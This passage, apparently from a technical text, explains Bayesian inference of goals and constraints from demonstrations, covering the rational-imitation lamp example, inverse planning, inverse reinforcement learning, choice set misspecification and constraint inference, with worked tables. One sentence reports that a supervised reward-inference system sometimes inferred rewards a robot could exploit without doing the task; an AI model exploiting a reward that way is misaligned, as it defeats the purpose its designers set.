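| What the adult wants | Hands free: product | Hands free: posterior | Hands occupied: product | Hands occupied: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the light | 0.0587 | 23.9% | 0.4404 | 67.3% |
| The light, and to use her head | 0.1758 | 71.8% | 0.1995 | 30.5% |
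| Neither | 0.0105 | 4.3% | 0.0142 | 2.2% |
| Total | 0.2450 | 100% | 0.6541 | 100% |

The blanket greatly weakens the evidence about the means but barely changes the conclusion about the goal. With free hands, an adult who cares about using her head is 7.5 times as likely to produce the head touch as one who wants only the light. With full hands, she is only 1.13 times as likely. The probability that the adult wants the light, which is the sum of the first two rows, is 95.7% with free hands and 97.8% with full hands.

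The adult's action is still evidence about her goal because she could have done nothing instead. If somebody had pushed her head onto the lamp, she would have had only one option, every probability in the first step would have been 1, and the observer would have learned nothing.

The probability of a head preference rises from 20% to 30.5% even when the adult's hands are full. Most of this rise comes from the third row. The touch nearly rules out that the adult wants neither, so most of the probability of that possibility is redistributed to the other two.

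### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the calculation with other values of beta.

| Beta | Head matters, hands free | Head matters, hands occupied | Wants light, hands free | Wants light, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 31.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 30.5% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 28.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Very large | 100% | 28.6% | 100% | 100% |

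When beta is zero, actions carry no information and the priors don't change. If the adult's hands were free, the conclusion about the means depends heavily on beta, because an unreliable adult might have used her head for no reason. If her hands were full, the conclusion hardly depends on beta, since even a perfectly reliable adult would have had to use her head. Beta and the rewards appear only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling beta. An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether someone wants a thing badly or just chooses carefully.

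The prior matters just as much. If the observer thinks very few people care about lighting lamps with their heads, they might lower that prior from 0.2 to 0.05 and raise "only the light" to 0.65. With beta back at 1, the posterior for the head preference falls to 34% when the hands are free and 8% when they are full. The blanket still makes a large difference, but this observer now considers the head preference less likely than not even when the hands are free.

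The choice of candidate goals is the easiest assumption to overlook. An adult who touches a lamp with her head may be playing, with no interest in the light. We can add this as a fourth candidate, with rewards of −1 for the hand, 3 for the head and 0 for doing nothing, and give it a prior of 0.1 taken from the prior on "neither". After a head touch with free hands, the probability that the adult wants the light is now 70%, almost the same as before she moved. If her hands are full, it is 86%. The first calculation made the goal look secure in both conditions partly because it excluded the possibility that she enjoys the head touch for its own sake.

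### Routes through a maze

Adults seem to consider alternatives in roughly this way, at least when they watch simple animations. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people a small circle moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals. The researchers called their method *inverse planning* because it starts with a program that plans efficient routes, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the route. The program favours routes with a shorter total length and excludes moves that an obstacle blocks.

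A wall stood between the circle and two of the goals, A at the top right and B at the bottom right. When the wall was solid, the circle had to go round the top to reach either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, people who saw the same route rated B much less likely, since a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. Here, the reverse of the blanket case, adding an option makes an uninformative movement evidence of the goal.

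Baker and colleagues collected ratings for 99 such animations and compared them with several models. In the best model, the circle could occasionally change its goal, and the predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. A crude rule based only on the circle's latest step reached 0.96, because the two make the same prediction on most animations. They differ just after the circle has passed the wall, while its latest steps still fit A and B equally well. The crude rule then gives the two goals almost equal ratings, but people who had seen the circle go round a wall with a gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The evidence that people remember the rejected shortcut comes from these few animations.

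The same data show that an estimate of beta depends on the list of candidate goals. A model with one fixed goal for the circle could explain detours only as mistakes, and it fitted best with beta at 0.5. When the model allowed the goal to change, it could explain some detours as changes of goal, and the best value rose to 2. An observer who leaves out the right goal may conclude that the demonstrator is careless.

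No single list worked best in every experiment. Another 16 people saw the whole route and then judged what the circle had been aiming for earlier. The model with changing goals correlated with their ratings at 0.95, and the model with one fixed goal at only 0.57. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four routes and predicted the next. The best model there allowed a *subgoal*, a place the circle wants to visit on the way, and correlated at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the model with changing goals. A long enough series of subgoals fits any route perfectly, so the prior has to make them improbable. An observer then infers one only when the detour is long or keeps recurring.

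Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe apply the same idea to the infants' lamp in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier version of this work. They treat the head touch as a possible "complex goal", which combines an end with a means, and they give such goals a lower prior than simple ones. They tested the idea on 16 adults, who watched series of four runs in which a mouse went to a piece of cheese, each time through the same unmarked spot. When the spot lay on a more or less direct route, people kept expecting the mouse to run straight to the cheese. When the mouse went out of its way to reach the spot, people became more confident with each run that it would do so again.

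### From a list of goals to a reward function

In a maze with three letters in it, the learner has a short list of possible goals. For most tasks there is no such list, and the learner has to consider every way of assigning rewards to the possible states of the world. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies Bayes' rule to this much larger set. In the paper's example, a demonstrator's choices among four states make sense if any one of three states is the valuable one, so the method returns a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer.

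Their formula has the same exponential form, with two changes. The value of an action includes all the reward the demonstrator can expect to collect afterwards, since a step that earns nothing immediately may lead to reward later. They also assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed rule, which lets them multiply the probabilities of successive actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a related version in which the sum runs over whole sequences of decisions.

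When an observer multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, each repetition can add evidence. In the infants' experiment, the adult lit the lamp with her head three times. If each touch was a separate choice, the illustrative numbers for the lamp give a 99% probability that using her head mattered when her hands were free, but only 37% when they were full. An observer learns very little about whether someone likes an action from seeing them forced to repeat it. The 99% is probably too high, because someone who has used her head once may do it again out of habit, in which case the second and third touches are not independent evidence.

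Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a learner who is still uncertain about the reward function loses least on average by acting on the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. After the learner sees one head touch with the adult's hands free, the average reward is 4.7 for using the head and 3.8 for using the hand. If the adult's hands are full, it is 3.1 for the head and 3.9 for the hand. A learner with free hands who adopts the adult's wishes would therefore copy the head touch in the first case and use a hand in the second. Gergely and his colleagues reported this pattern in infants, although by these numbers, every infant in a group would do the same thing.

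### Simulated infants and chimpanzees

Lopes and colleagues built a formula of this kind into their program, which weighs the learner's own preferences, the observed result and the inferred intention. To simulate the blanket, they removed "use hand" from the demonstrator's options but kept it among the learner's. The program assigns every goal the same probability before the demonstration and selects the most probable one afterward. Because it breaks ties at random, they ran each simulation 1,000 times.

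The simulated learner copied the head touch more often after the hands-free demonstration whenever the inferred intention had any weight. This supports the logic of rational imitation, because the difference follows from the actions available to the demonstrator, without special tuning. The simulation can't explain the percentages found in infants, since Lopes and colleagues offer no method for choosing the weights. They also point out that their program requires fewer assumptions than Gergely and his colleagues made. The forehead need not have a hidden advantage, and the results would be the same if the adult had wanted only to touch the lamp, whether or not it lit up.

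They also simulated a study in which an adult pushed a stick into a hole on top of a box, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which released a reward. When the box was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, chimpanzees mostly left it out, but three- and four-year-old children still copied it. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied it too. In the simulation, a learner facing the opaque box doesn't know that it can go straight to the front hole, so it has no alternative to compare with the demonstration and copies both steps whatever its weights.

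For the transparent box, the program matches the behavior of both species if the children's weight on the inferred intention is higher. As Lopes and colleagues acknowledge, this describes the difference without explaining it, because they set the weight high for children and the model includes no reason why children should care more.

### Simulating the body

For the lamp and the maze, a researcher can list the options by hand. A person reaching across a table has endlessly many possible movements, which depend on the length of her arms, how her joints bend and whether she can keep her balance. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) used a physics simulator to work out what the body can do. They filmed two people reaching for one of 18 objects on a table, sometimes over a transparent barrier, and built a simulated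 skeleton with each person's proportions.

For each object, the program plans reaches that save energy, avoid collisions and keep the skeleton from falling over. It then compares the simulated wrist's path with the real one. The closer the match, the more likely that object is the target. The constraint shapes the reaches that the simulator can produce, rather than entering through a sum over alternatives. A barrier in the way of an object therefore changes the predicted reach for that object.

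In three experiments with 140 people in all, participants watched part of a reach and guessed which object the hand was reaching for. Qian and colleagues compared their guesses with the simulation and with three shortcuts: picking the object nearest the wrist, extending the wrist's path in a straight line, and extending it along a curve. The simulation matched people's guesses slightly better early in a reach, mainly when there was a barrier. For example, it could identify one object behind the barrier as soon as the arm began to rise, while the curve pointed to that object only after the hand had crossed the barrier. Later in the reach, the shortcuts matched people's guesses about as well as the simulation did, and in some conditions they did better.

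The advantage was small, and noise in the recordings may have hidden part of it. The simulated body has a torso on a moving platform instead of legs, and it can't stand on tiptoe, as people do when an object is hard to reach. The program therefore underestimates the choice set for such reaches.

### Choices nobody sees being made

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running. The robot can therefore treat being switched off as the person's choice between two trajectories, stopping where it is or carrying on, and infer that the person preferred the first. Instructions work the same way. A robot could obey the order "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but it can infer that the person wanted something else, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

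Demonstrations fit the same scheme, but the learner has to guess the choice set. In the lamp example, an observer who doesn't notice that the blanket occupies the adult's hands will use a sum with three terms instead of two. The observer will then put the probability that the adult cares about using her head at 72% instead of 30%, even if every later step of the calculation is correct.

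## Estimating what the demonstrator could have done

Suppose a film shows an adult turning on a lamp with her forehead, but only her head and the lamp are in the frame. Her hands may be free or occupied, perhaps by a blanket, and the observer can't tell which. The observer can treat this as a second unknown and estimate it together with her goal, rather than assume that her hands are free.

The calculation keeps the illustrative rewards and priors of the lamp example, with beta at 1. Suppose the observer initially thinks the demonstrator's hands are equally likely to be full or free, whatever her goal. Combining the three goals with the two states of her hands gives six possibilities. Bayes' rule works as before, except that each product also includes the prior for the state of her hands (one half).

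| What the adult wants | Hands free | Hands occupied | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the light | 6.5% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| The light, and to use her head | 19.6% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Total | 27.2% | 72.8% | 100% |

The head touch raises the probability that her hands are full from 50% to about 73%, although the film never shows her hands. The probability rises because, across all three goals, she is more than twice as likely to use her head when her hands are full (65.4%) as when they are free (24.5%).

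The probability that using her head matters to her is now about 42%. The two explanations compete, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. If the camera pulls back and shows her hands lying on the table, the probability rises to 72%. If it shows the blanket, the probability falls to 30.5%.

Watching the demonstrator repeat the head touch helps little. After three head touches, the probability that her hands are full is 80% and the probability that using her head matters is 49%, assuming her hands are either full throughout or free throughout. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but someone with full hands and someone who prefers using her head would both repeat the action. The observer would learn more from a single hand press, because it would show that she had a hand free.

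The answer also depends on how common the observer thinks hidden constraints are. If the observer thinks that only one adult in twenty has her hands full, seeing a head touch raises the probability that this adult does to just 12%, and the probability that her head matters is 67%.

### Essays on an assigned side

Social psychologists have debated for decades whether people make this kind of inference badly. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) revisits a 1967 experiment in which students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Even when the students knew that an instructor had assigned the position, they thought the author held it. Psychologists named this the *correspondence bias*, and most consider it an error, reasoning that an essay reveals nothing about its author's views if the author couldn't choose the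 position.

Walker and colleagues reply that authors usually have some choice. When another researcher instructed students to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. If opponents of the policy refuse more often than supporters, supporters write a disproportionate share of the essays, and a reader is right to think an essay's author somewhat more likely to support the policy. Similarly, if 73% of museum visitors would put money in a donation jar unobserved and 92% do so while an attendant watches, an observed donation is weaker evidence of generosity than an unobserved one, but it is still evidence.

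*Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) gives the conditions under which a constraint would remove the evidence completely. The assignment must be unrelated to the author's attitude, and it must be equally compelling whatever that attitude is. The lamp example meets the first condition only because the observer assumed that the demonstrator's hands are equally likely to be full whatever she wants. That assumption would be wrong if people who dislike using their hands tend to wrap themselves in blankets. The example narrowly fails the second condition, since an adult with full hands is slightly more likely to bother with the lamp if she enjoys using her head.

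The readers may still be wrong about the writers' attitudes. Jennings notes that readers' estimates of those attitudes are closer to the positions in the essays than the writers' own reports are. The readers may be reasoning consistently from mistaken assumptions, for example about how hard it was to refuse, and Jennings recommends studying those assumptions more and the reasoning less.

Walker and colleagues discuss experiments on the reverse inference, in which people who know someone's disposition infer the pressure of the situation from what that person does. In the lamp example, an observer who knows that the adult wants only the light and sees her use her head can infer an 88% probability that her hands are full. If the observer knows that she likes using her head, that probability is only 53%.

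### The packet nobody noticed

A learner that considers both free and full hands has at least included the truth among its possibilities. Many robots instead work with one fixed list of options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) asked what happens when that list is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, never having noticed a cheaper, dull-looking packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

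Freedman and colleagues use *choice set misspecification* to mean a difference between the options the demonstrator really had and the options the learner assumes. Sometimes the learner can detect it. If the shopper comes home with a packet that wasn't on the robot's list, the list must be wrong, and they think the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. They therefore studied cases where the demonstrator's choice is in both the real and the assumed set of options, so the robot can't detect the error.

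They sorted these cases by how the two lists overlap and by whether the demonstrator had access to the best option on either list, as measured by the demonstrator's real reward function. This gives five classes, because a learner's list that contains only options the demonstrator had can't include a better one that the demonstrator lacked.

| Class | What the learner's list contains | Best option open to the demonstrator? | Typical effect on confidence | Average regret |
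|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real options | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real options, plus false ones | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real options and some false ones | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real options, plus false ones | No | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some real options and some false ones | No | Varies | 2.059 |

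The results come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids. A demonstrator starts in the upper left corner, and the goal is in the lower right. Squares contain different amounts of lava. A trajectory's reward depends on how much lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The learner knows the weight on reaching the goal and has to infer the weights on lava and steps.

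Freedman and colleagues collected the trajectories that would be best under at least one possible reward function. They drew the lists at random from these trajectories, which gave 24 pairs of lists for each class. The simulated demonstrator always chose the best trajectory on the real list. The learner then inferred the reward function twice, once using the real list and once using the wrong one. *Regret* is how much worse the learner does with the wrong list than with the real one, measured by the demonstrator's real reward. It is negative when the wrong list helps.

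The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the learner did. The average for B3 is high because a few cases had very large regret. The largest, 24.7, accounts for about half of the average across the 24 cases in that class. The size of the average therefore means little, but the way such large regrets arise doesn't depend on the sample.

In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator can take only two trajectories, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's list of options includes both of these and some better ones, the learner still sees that the demonstrator avoided the trajectory with the most lava. It correctly infers that lava is bad, but wrongly infers that the demonstrator likes long routes. If the list leaves out the rejected trajectory, the demonstrator's choice is the longest on the list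 and crosses the most lava, so the learner concludes that the demonstrator likes both long routes and lava, when it actually dislikes both.

This can happen only in class B3. In B2, the learner's list contains everything the demonstrator turned down, so it contains something worse than the demonstration as long as the demonstrator had a real choice. In the classes where the best option was available, the demonstration is that option.

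Freedman and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result, that the regret from A1 and A2 can cancel out. Swapping the learner's list with the demonstrator's turns a case of A1 into a case of A2. If the demonstrator would choose the same trajectory from either list, the learner gains in one case what it loses in the other. Its expected regret is therefore zero if it is equally likely to face each case and the swapped version. But this doesn't help a designer whose errors all go the same way, as they do when every robot assumes that every user can do anything the robot can do.

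In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal instead of a random list. This is a plausible habit, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The best trajectory in this grid avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected the better trajectory, and its regret was 0.666. It was less confident than a learner with the right list, which shows that a learner can be appropriately uncertain and still act on a bad estimate.

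### Spilled coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example, in which the user can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup, can illustrate the same mistake. Suppose there are five possible outcomes, from spilling nothing to spilling the whole cup in steps of a quarter. Each quarter spilled lowers the reward by 1 unit for someone who wants the cup upright and raises it by 1 unit for someone who wants it spilled. The robot initially considers these two wishes equally likely, beta is 1, and the user spills three quarters.

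| Spills the robot thinks the user could have produced | Wants it upright | Wants it spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters or all (the truth) | 73% | 27% |
| Three quarters only | 50% | 50% |
| Any amount | 12% | 88% |
| Anything except the whole cup | 5% | 95% |

If the robot considers only the user's real options, it correctly infers that three quarters was the better of two bad results. If it assumes the user had only one option, it learns nothing. If it assumes every outcome was possible, it becomes fairly sure that the user wants coffee on the floor, and surer still if it leaves out the option of spilling the whole cup. The last row is a small example of Freedman's worst class.

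The robot can't avoid the problem by waiting for the user to demonstrate everything she can do, because she is trying to show good trajectories and seldom shows the bad ones that would reveal her limits. Jonnavittula and Losey prove an upper bound on the chance of ever seeing the worst trajectory. If the user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and beta is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

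Their method therefore invents alternatives, on the principle that a user could probably have done something similar to the demonstration or simpler. It does this in three ways:

- It adds small random deformations to the demonstrated trajectory, as if the user had sometimes pressed the joystick the wrong way.
- It looks for a nearby trajectory that needs fewer commands, by minimising the distance from the demonstration plus a penalty on the size of the commands.
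- It looks for a nearby trajectory in which the user holds the joystick steadier, by penalising changes from one command to the next.

The robot then compares the demonstration only with these alternatives and with the user's other demonstrations. Giving fewer commands or holding the joystick still will usually spill more. The user's own trajectory looks, by comparison, like an effort to keep the cup level, and the robot can then carry it more steadily than she did.

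Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on simulated people with built-in limits. One had to steer three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Others had slow reactions and had to land a spacecraft or balance a pole. The method assigned more probability to the true reward function than did a learner that assumed people could do anything or one that considered only random deformations.

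They also ran a study in which 10 students used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a waste bin, but students could control only the position of its hand. In another, they stacked a marker while the system added noise to the arm's movements. In the third, moving the arm across the table tilted the coffee cup. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The method estimated the reward weights more accurately than either alternative, produced better trajectories, and received higher ratings from the students.

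The experimenters constrained every participant, so the study shows that the method helps people who can't do what they want. It didn't include a task in which someone tilted the cup on purpose.

### Whether too many options make a learner overconfident

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a learner with too many options on its list is overconfident and one with too few is too cautious. Freedman and colleagues found the opposite in simulations, where the median learner was overconfident with too few options and too cautious with too many. Both papers measure confidence by *entropy*, which is zero when the learner is certain and highest when every candidate is equally likely, and compare the learner's entropy with that of a learner that knows the real options.

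The proof relies on a perfectly reliable demonstrator. If people always choose the best option, each candidate reward function either predicts the demonstration with certainty or is impossible. Adding an option to the list can only rule out more candidates, because the new option may beat the demonstration. A longer list therefore leaves the same candidates or fewer. (Even then, the learner doesn't always become more confident. If it starts with one candidate at 90% and two at 5% and then rules out the favourite, it ends up undecided between the other two.)

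The simulated demonstrators in the study by Freedman and colleagues also chose the best available option every time, but the learner used the Boltzmann model, which allows for mistakes. A candidate goal that makes the demonstration look like a poor choice therefore becomes less probable but isn't ruled out. The next table uses the lamp example to show how much this can matter. The adult's hands are full, which one observer knows, while the other wrongly assumes the hands are free. With three candidate goals, entropy can't exceed 1.58 bits.

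| Beta | Entropy if the observer knows her hands are full | Entropy if the observer assumes they are free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 bits | 1.41 bits |
| 1 | 1.03 bits | 1.03 bits |
| 2 | 0.88 bits | 0.29 bits |

The observer who counts one option too many is less confident than the other observer when beta is 0.5 and much more confident when it is 2. When beta is 1, they are equally confident but reach different conclusions, with one thinking that the adult probably wants only the light and the other that she probably cares about using her head.

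Beta can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement, because the learners with too many options were still overconfident when Jonnavittula and Losey dropped the assumption of perfect reliability in their simulations. The two papers also differ in where the lists come from. Freedman and colleagues drew theirs at random from trajectories that are each best for some reward function. Jonnavittula and Losey gave their simulated people specific handicaps, such as short sight or slow reactions, and generated the shorter lists from the demonstrations. Neither paper changes one of these features while holding the others fixed, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

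### Too few or too many

The two papers also end with opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a short one.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the worst class of error occurs only when the list both includes things the demonstrator couldn't do and leaves out things the demonstrator could do. A list avoids this error if it is long enough to contain every real option or short enough to contain only real options, so the risk is with lists in between. With a long list, however, the learner can still make the ordinary version of the coffee mistake, which is to compare the user with an expert. In the simulations of Freedman and colleagues, that version (B2) had an average regret of 0.228, against 0.04 for a list that was too short. With 24 cases in each class and such varied results, this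 difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support their preference for long lists.

In practice, it is hard to be sure that a short list contains only trajectories the user could have produced. A random deformation of her trajectory may hold the cup straighter than she ever could. The robot will then infer that she rejected a better trajectory, which is the situation where the worst errors occur. The alternatives with fewer or steadier commands probably offset this partly, because they tend to be worse than the demonstration.

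A short list has two problems of its own. The robot may learn nothing, as in the second row of the coffee table, or it may attribute to the constraint something the user meant to do. Suppose a third kind of user wants to pour out exactly three quarters of the cup, and loses 1 unit for every quarter more or less than that. If the robot assumes that she could only have spilled three quarters or all of it, this user and the one who wants the cup upright are equally likely to spill three quarters, at 73% each, so the robot can't use the demonstration to tell them apart. If she could have spilled any amount, and the robot knew it, the demonstration would favour the deliberate pourer by about 16 to 1.

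Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their method implicitly treats the demonstrations as the limit of what the user can do. That is a reasonable default for someone who struggles with a joystick, but with a skilled user, the robot will treat a deliberate tilt as an accident and "correct" it. Designers should use different lists for users they know are skilled. If they don't know, they would do better to estimate the user's skill along with the goal, as the observer of the cropped film does with the adult's hands.

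### Estimating the limits, or asking about them

Several recent papers try to learn more about the demonstrator's options than a fixed list allows. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the goal is known but the constraint is not. In its simulations, two robots carry a beam or rod together, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn beyond a certain angle. A helper watches them, then replaces the healthy robot and has to carry the object around obstacles with the same faulty partner.

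The helper scores each possible fault by how well it predicts what both robots did. A joint that never turns far may be stuck, or the task may never have required it to turn far, but if the healthy robot makes extra movements to compensate, that suggests the joint is stuck. With two arms on moving bases and eight demonstrations, the helper got 0.9% of the fault description wrong, compared with 4.2% when it ignored the healthy robot. In the simpler task with a rod, eight demonstrations were enough whether or not the helper considered the healthy robot.

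On the new task with moving bases, the helper succeeded in 63% of trials. A helper given the true fault succeeded in 70%, one given no information about the fault succeeded in 26%, and one that copied the earlier demonstrations never succeeded. Ye and colleagues recognise that these conditions are favourable. The helper is given the goal and a complete list of possible faults, and it uses the same model of behaviour that generated the demonstrations. A helper assisting a person with a tremor and an unknown goal would have none of these advantages.

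*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates goals and constraints together from many demonstrators. It assumes that they have different preferences but share the same physical constraints, and it looks for those constraints among the states that none of them visits. The different preferences help because one person may avoid a state by choice, but a state that people with very different goals all avoid is more likely to be out of reach. The assumption of shared constraints is hard to defend for users of assistive robots, whose abilities differ.

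Another approach does without a list of options. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples to predict the reward function from demonstrations. In tests where a simulated arm had to pick up and place objects, the demonstrations were gestures that reached towards the goal and never moved anything. An arm trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstration scored zero or less. But this approach depends on its training examples, as the earlier ones depended on the list of options. When the examples didn't cover all the situations a robot might explore, the system sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

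Freedman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a robot might check its list with the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask what matters to the person instead. It gives each feature of the task its own beta for how consistently the demonstrator attends to that feature. As in the lamp example, only the product of beta and reward counts, so a person who doesn't care how close the arm comes to a laptop produces the same evidence as one who cares but is too busy keeping a coffee cup upright.

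Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature. They made it worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

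The improvement is small but statistically clear. But the experimenters had told everyone beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study shows that a question can redirect someone's attention, but it doesn't test whether the answer can be used to tell people who forgot about the laptop from people who don't care about it. Asking for another demonstration also helps little when the problem is physical. A user who can't hold the cup level with a joystick will spill the coffee again, and the robot won't learn why unless she can tell it.

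## Telling an inability from a rule the demonstrator keeps

Suppose a learner watches a lorry driver make ten trips from a depot to a shop. A shortcut through a residential street would save several minutes, but the driver never takes it. The street may pass under a bridge that is too low for the lorry, or the driver may be following a rule that only residents may drive there. A learner in a small car should use the street if the bridge is the only reason, but not if there is a rule.

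### Inferring a limit from what never happens

*Constraint inference* means working out the limits on someone's behaviour from demonstrations that stay within them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model, which includes a known reward function, of how people would act without the unknown limit. They then look for behaviour that the model often predicts but the demonstrators never show.

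Their model is a Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories, and a limit removes some of them, as the blanket removed options in the lamp example. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of *p*, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely, and a set of *N* independent demonstrations becomes (1/(1 − *p*))<sup>*N*</sup> times as likely. The best explanation is therefore the limit that removes the most probability without removing anything a demonstrator did.

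Suppose the model predicts that the driver would take the shortcut on 60% of trips. Closing the street makes every other route 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, so ten trips that all avoid the shortcut become 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500, times as likely.

The factor depends on how often the model expects the demonstrator to take the short cut. If the model predicted it on only 2% of trips, ten trips without it would be only 1.2 times as likely if the street were closed as if it were open. Scobee and Sastry had this problem in a simulated grid, where their method missed a real ban on one diagonal move because the agent would rarely have wanted to make that move.

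The method also has to avoid finding too many limits, because a rule against everything the demonstrators didn't do would always fit best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They tried this on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, with a reward function learned from walks across the empty floor. The method detected the obstacle in the middle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

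### Why more trips don't help

This calculation does not depend on why the driver avoids the street. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The method removes the higher speeds and the higher accelerations from the car's options in the same way.

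The ten trips are therefore about 9,500 times more likely if the lorry doesn't fit, or if the driver always keeps the rule, than they would be without a limit. The table shows the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for some illustrative priors, assuming for simplicity that at most one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Before the trips | After ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing keeps the lorry out | 90% | 0.1% |
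| The lorry doesn't fit | 6% | 59.9% |
| The driver always keeps a residents' rule | 4% | 40.0% |

The learner is now almost certain that something keeps the lorry out, but an inability is still one and a half times as likely as a rule, and another hundred trips would not change that ratio.

Researchers call the wider family of these methods *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The learner plans the best behaviour under the limits it has found so far, compares it with the expert's, marks the places that only the learner visits as forbidden, and plans again until the two match. Most of these methods take the reward function as given, because many combinations of rewards and limits explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who avoids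 the street may be obeying a limit or may dislike the cobbles.

The survey's main table sorts 18 lines of work by features such as whether the environment is random and how much of it the demonstrations cover, but not by whether the demonstrator's limit is an inability or a prohibition. Omitting this distinction is reasonable when the learner has the same body as the demonstrator, since another lorry of the same height should avoid the street whether it can't fit or isn't allowed.

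More recent methods can also mistake an inability for a rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a program designed to avoid the need for examples of dangerous behaviour. It learns from safe demonstrations how the machine moves, generates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treats those as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulations, it recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. But the expert may have passed over a better alternative because it was impossible rather than forbidden. If a lorry has never gone under the bridge, there is no data on what would happen there, so the learned model may well treat the street as passable.

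### Changing the driver's situation

A learner can test the two explanations by watching the same driver after one of the limits is removed. If she switches to a lower lorry and starts using the street, the old lorry's height was probably the reason she avoided it. If she still goes the long way round, a rule becomes more likely, although she may be driving from habit or may not have noticed that she now fits under the bridge. Similarly, if the council suspends the residents' rule for a month and she still avoids the street, the learner should suspect that the bridge is the reason.

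Sometimes the learner can find out directly what the demonstrator is able to do. Chou and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how the demonstrator's machine moves and what its controls can do, and infer only the limits that this knowledge doesn't explain. In the lorry example, a learner that knows the lorry's height can tell whether the bridge explains the detour, but one that has the height wrong could mistake an inability for a rule.

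It also helps to see what the driver does when the detour is unusually bad for her. If her lorry is too tall for the street, she will always take the detour, but if it fits, she may break the rule when enough is at stake. Suppose breaking the rule lowers her reward by 6 units, the detour normally lowers it by 2, and beta is 1. If the lorry fits, she will use the street on about 2% of ordinary trips. One day she is carrying something urgent, and the detour would lower her reward by 10 units. If the lorry fits, there is now a 98% chance that she will use the street. If she still takes the detour, the probability that the lorry doesn't fit rises from 60% to about 99%.

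This test fails for people who keep a rule whatever the consequences, because their behaviour looks just like inability. A long detour on an ordinary day doesn't help much either. It shows that something strong keeps the demonstrator off the shorter route, but that could be either a low bridge or a strict conscience.

### Watching people with other limits

The learner could instead watch someone drive a small car. If a car driver with the same destination avoids the street on three trips, the probability of a rule rises from 40% to 91%, assuming car drivers would otherwise use the street 60% of the time. Ten trips would favour the rule by a factor of 9,500. With the lorry, the learner could infer nothing about the rule from the same factor. The lorry may also be too tall, but that doesn't matter to a learner in a car.

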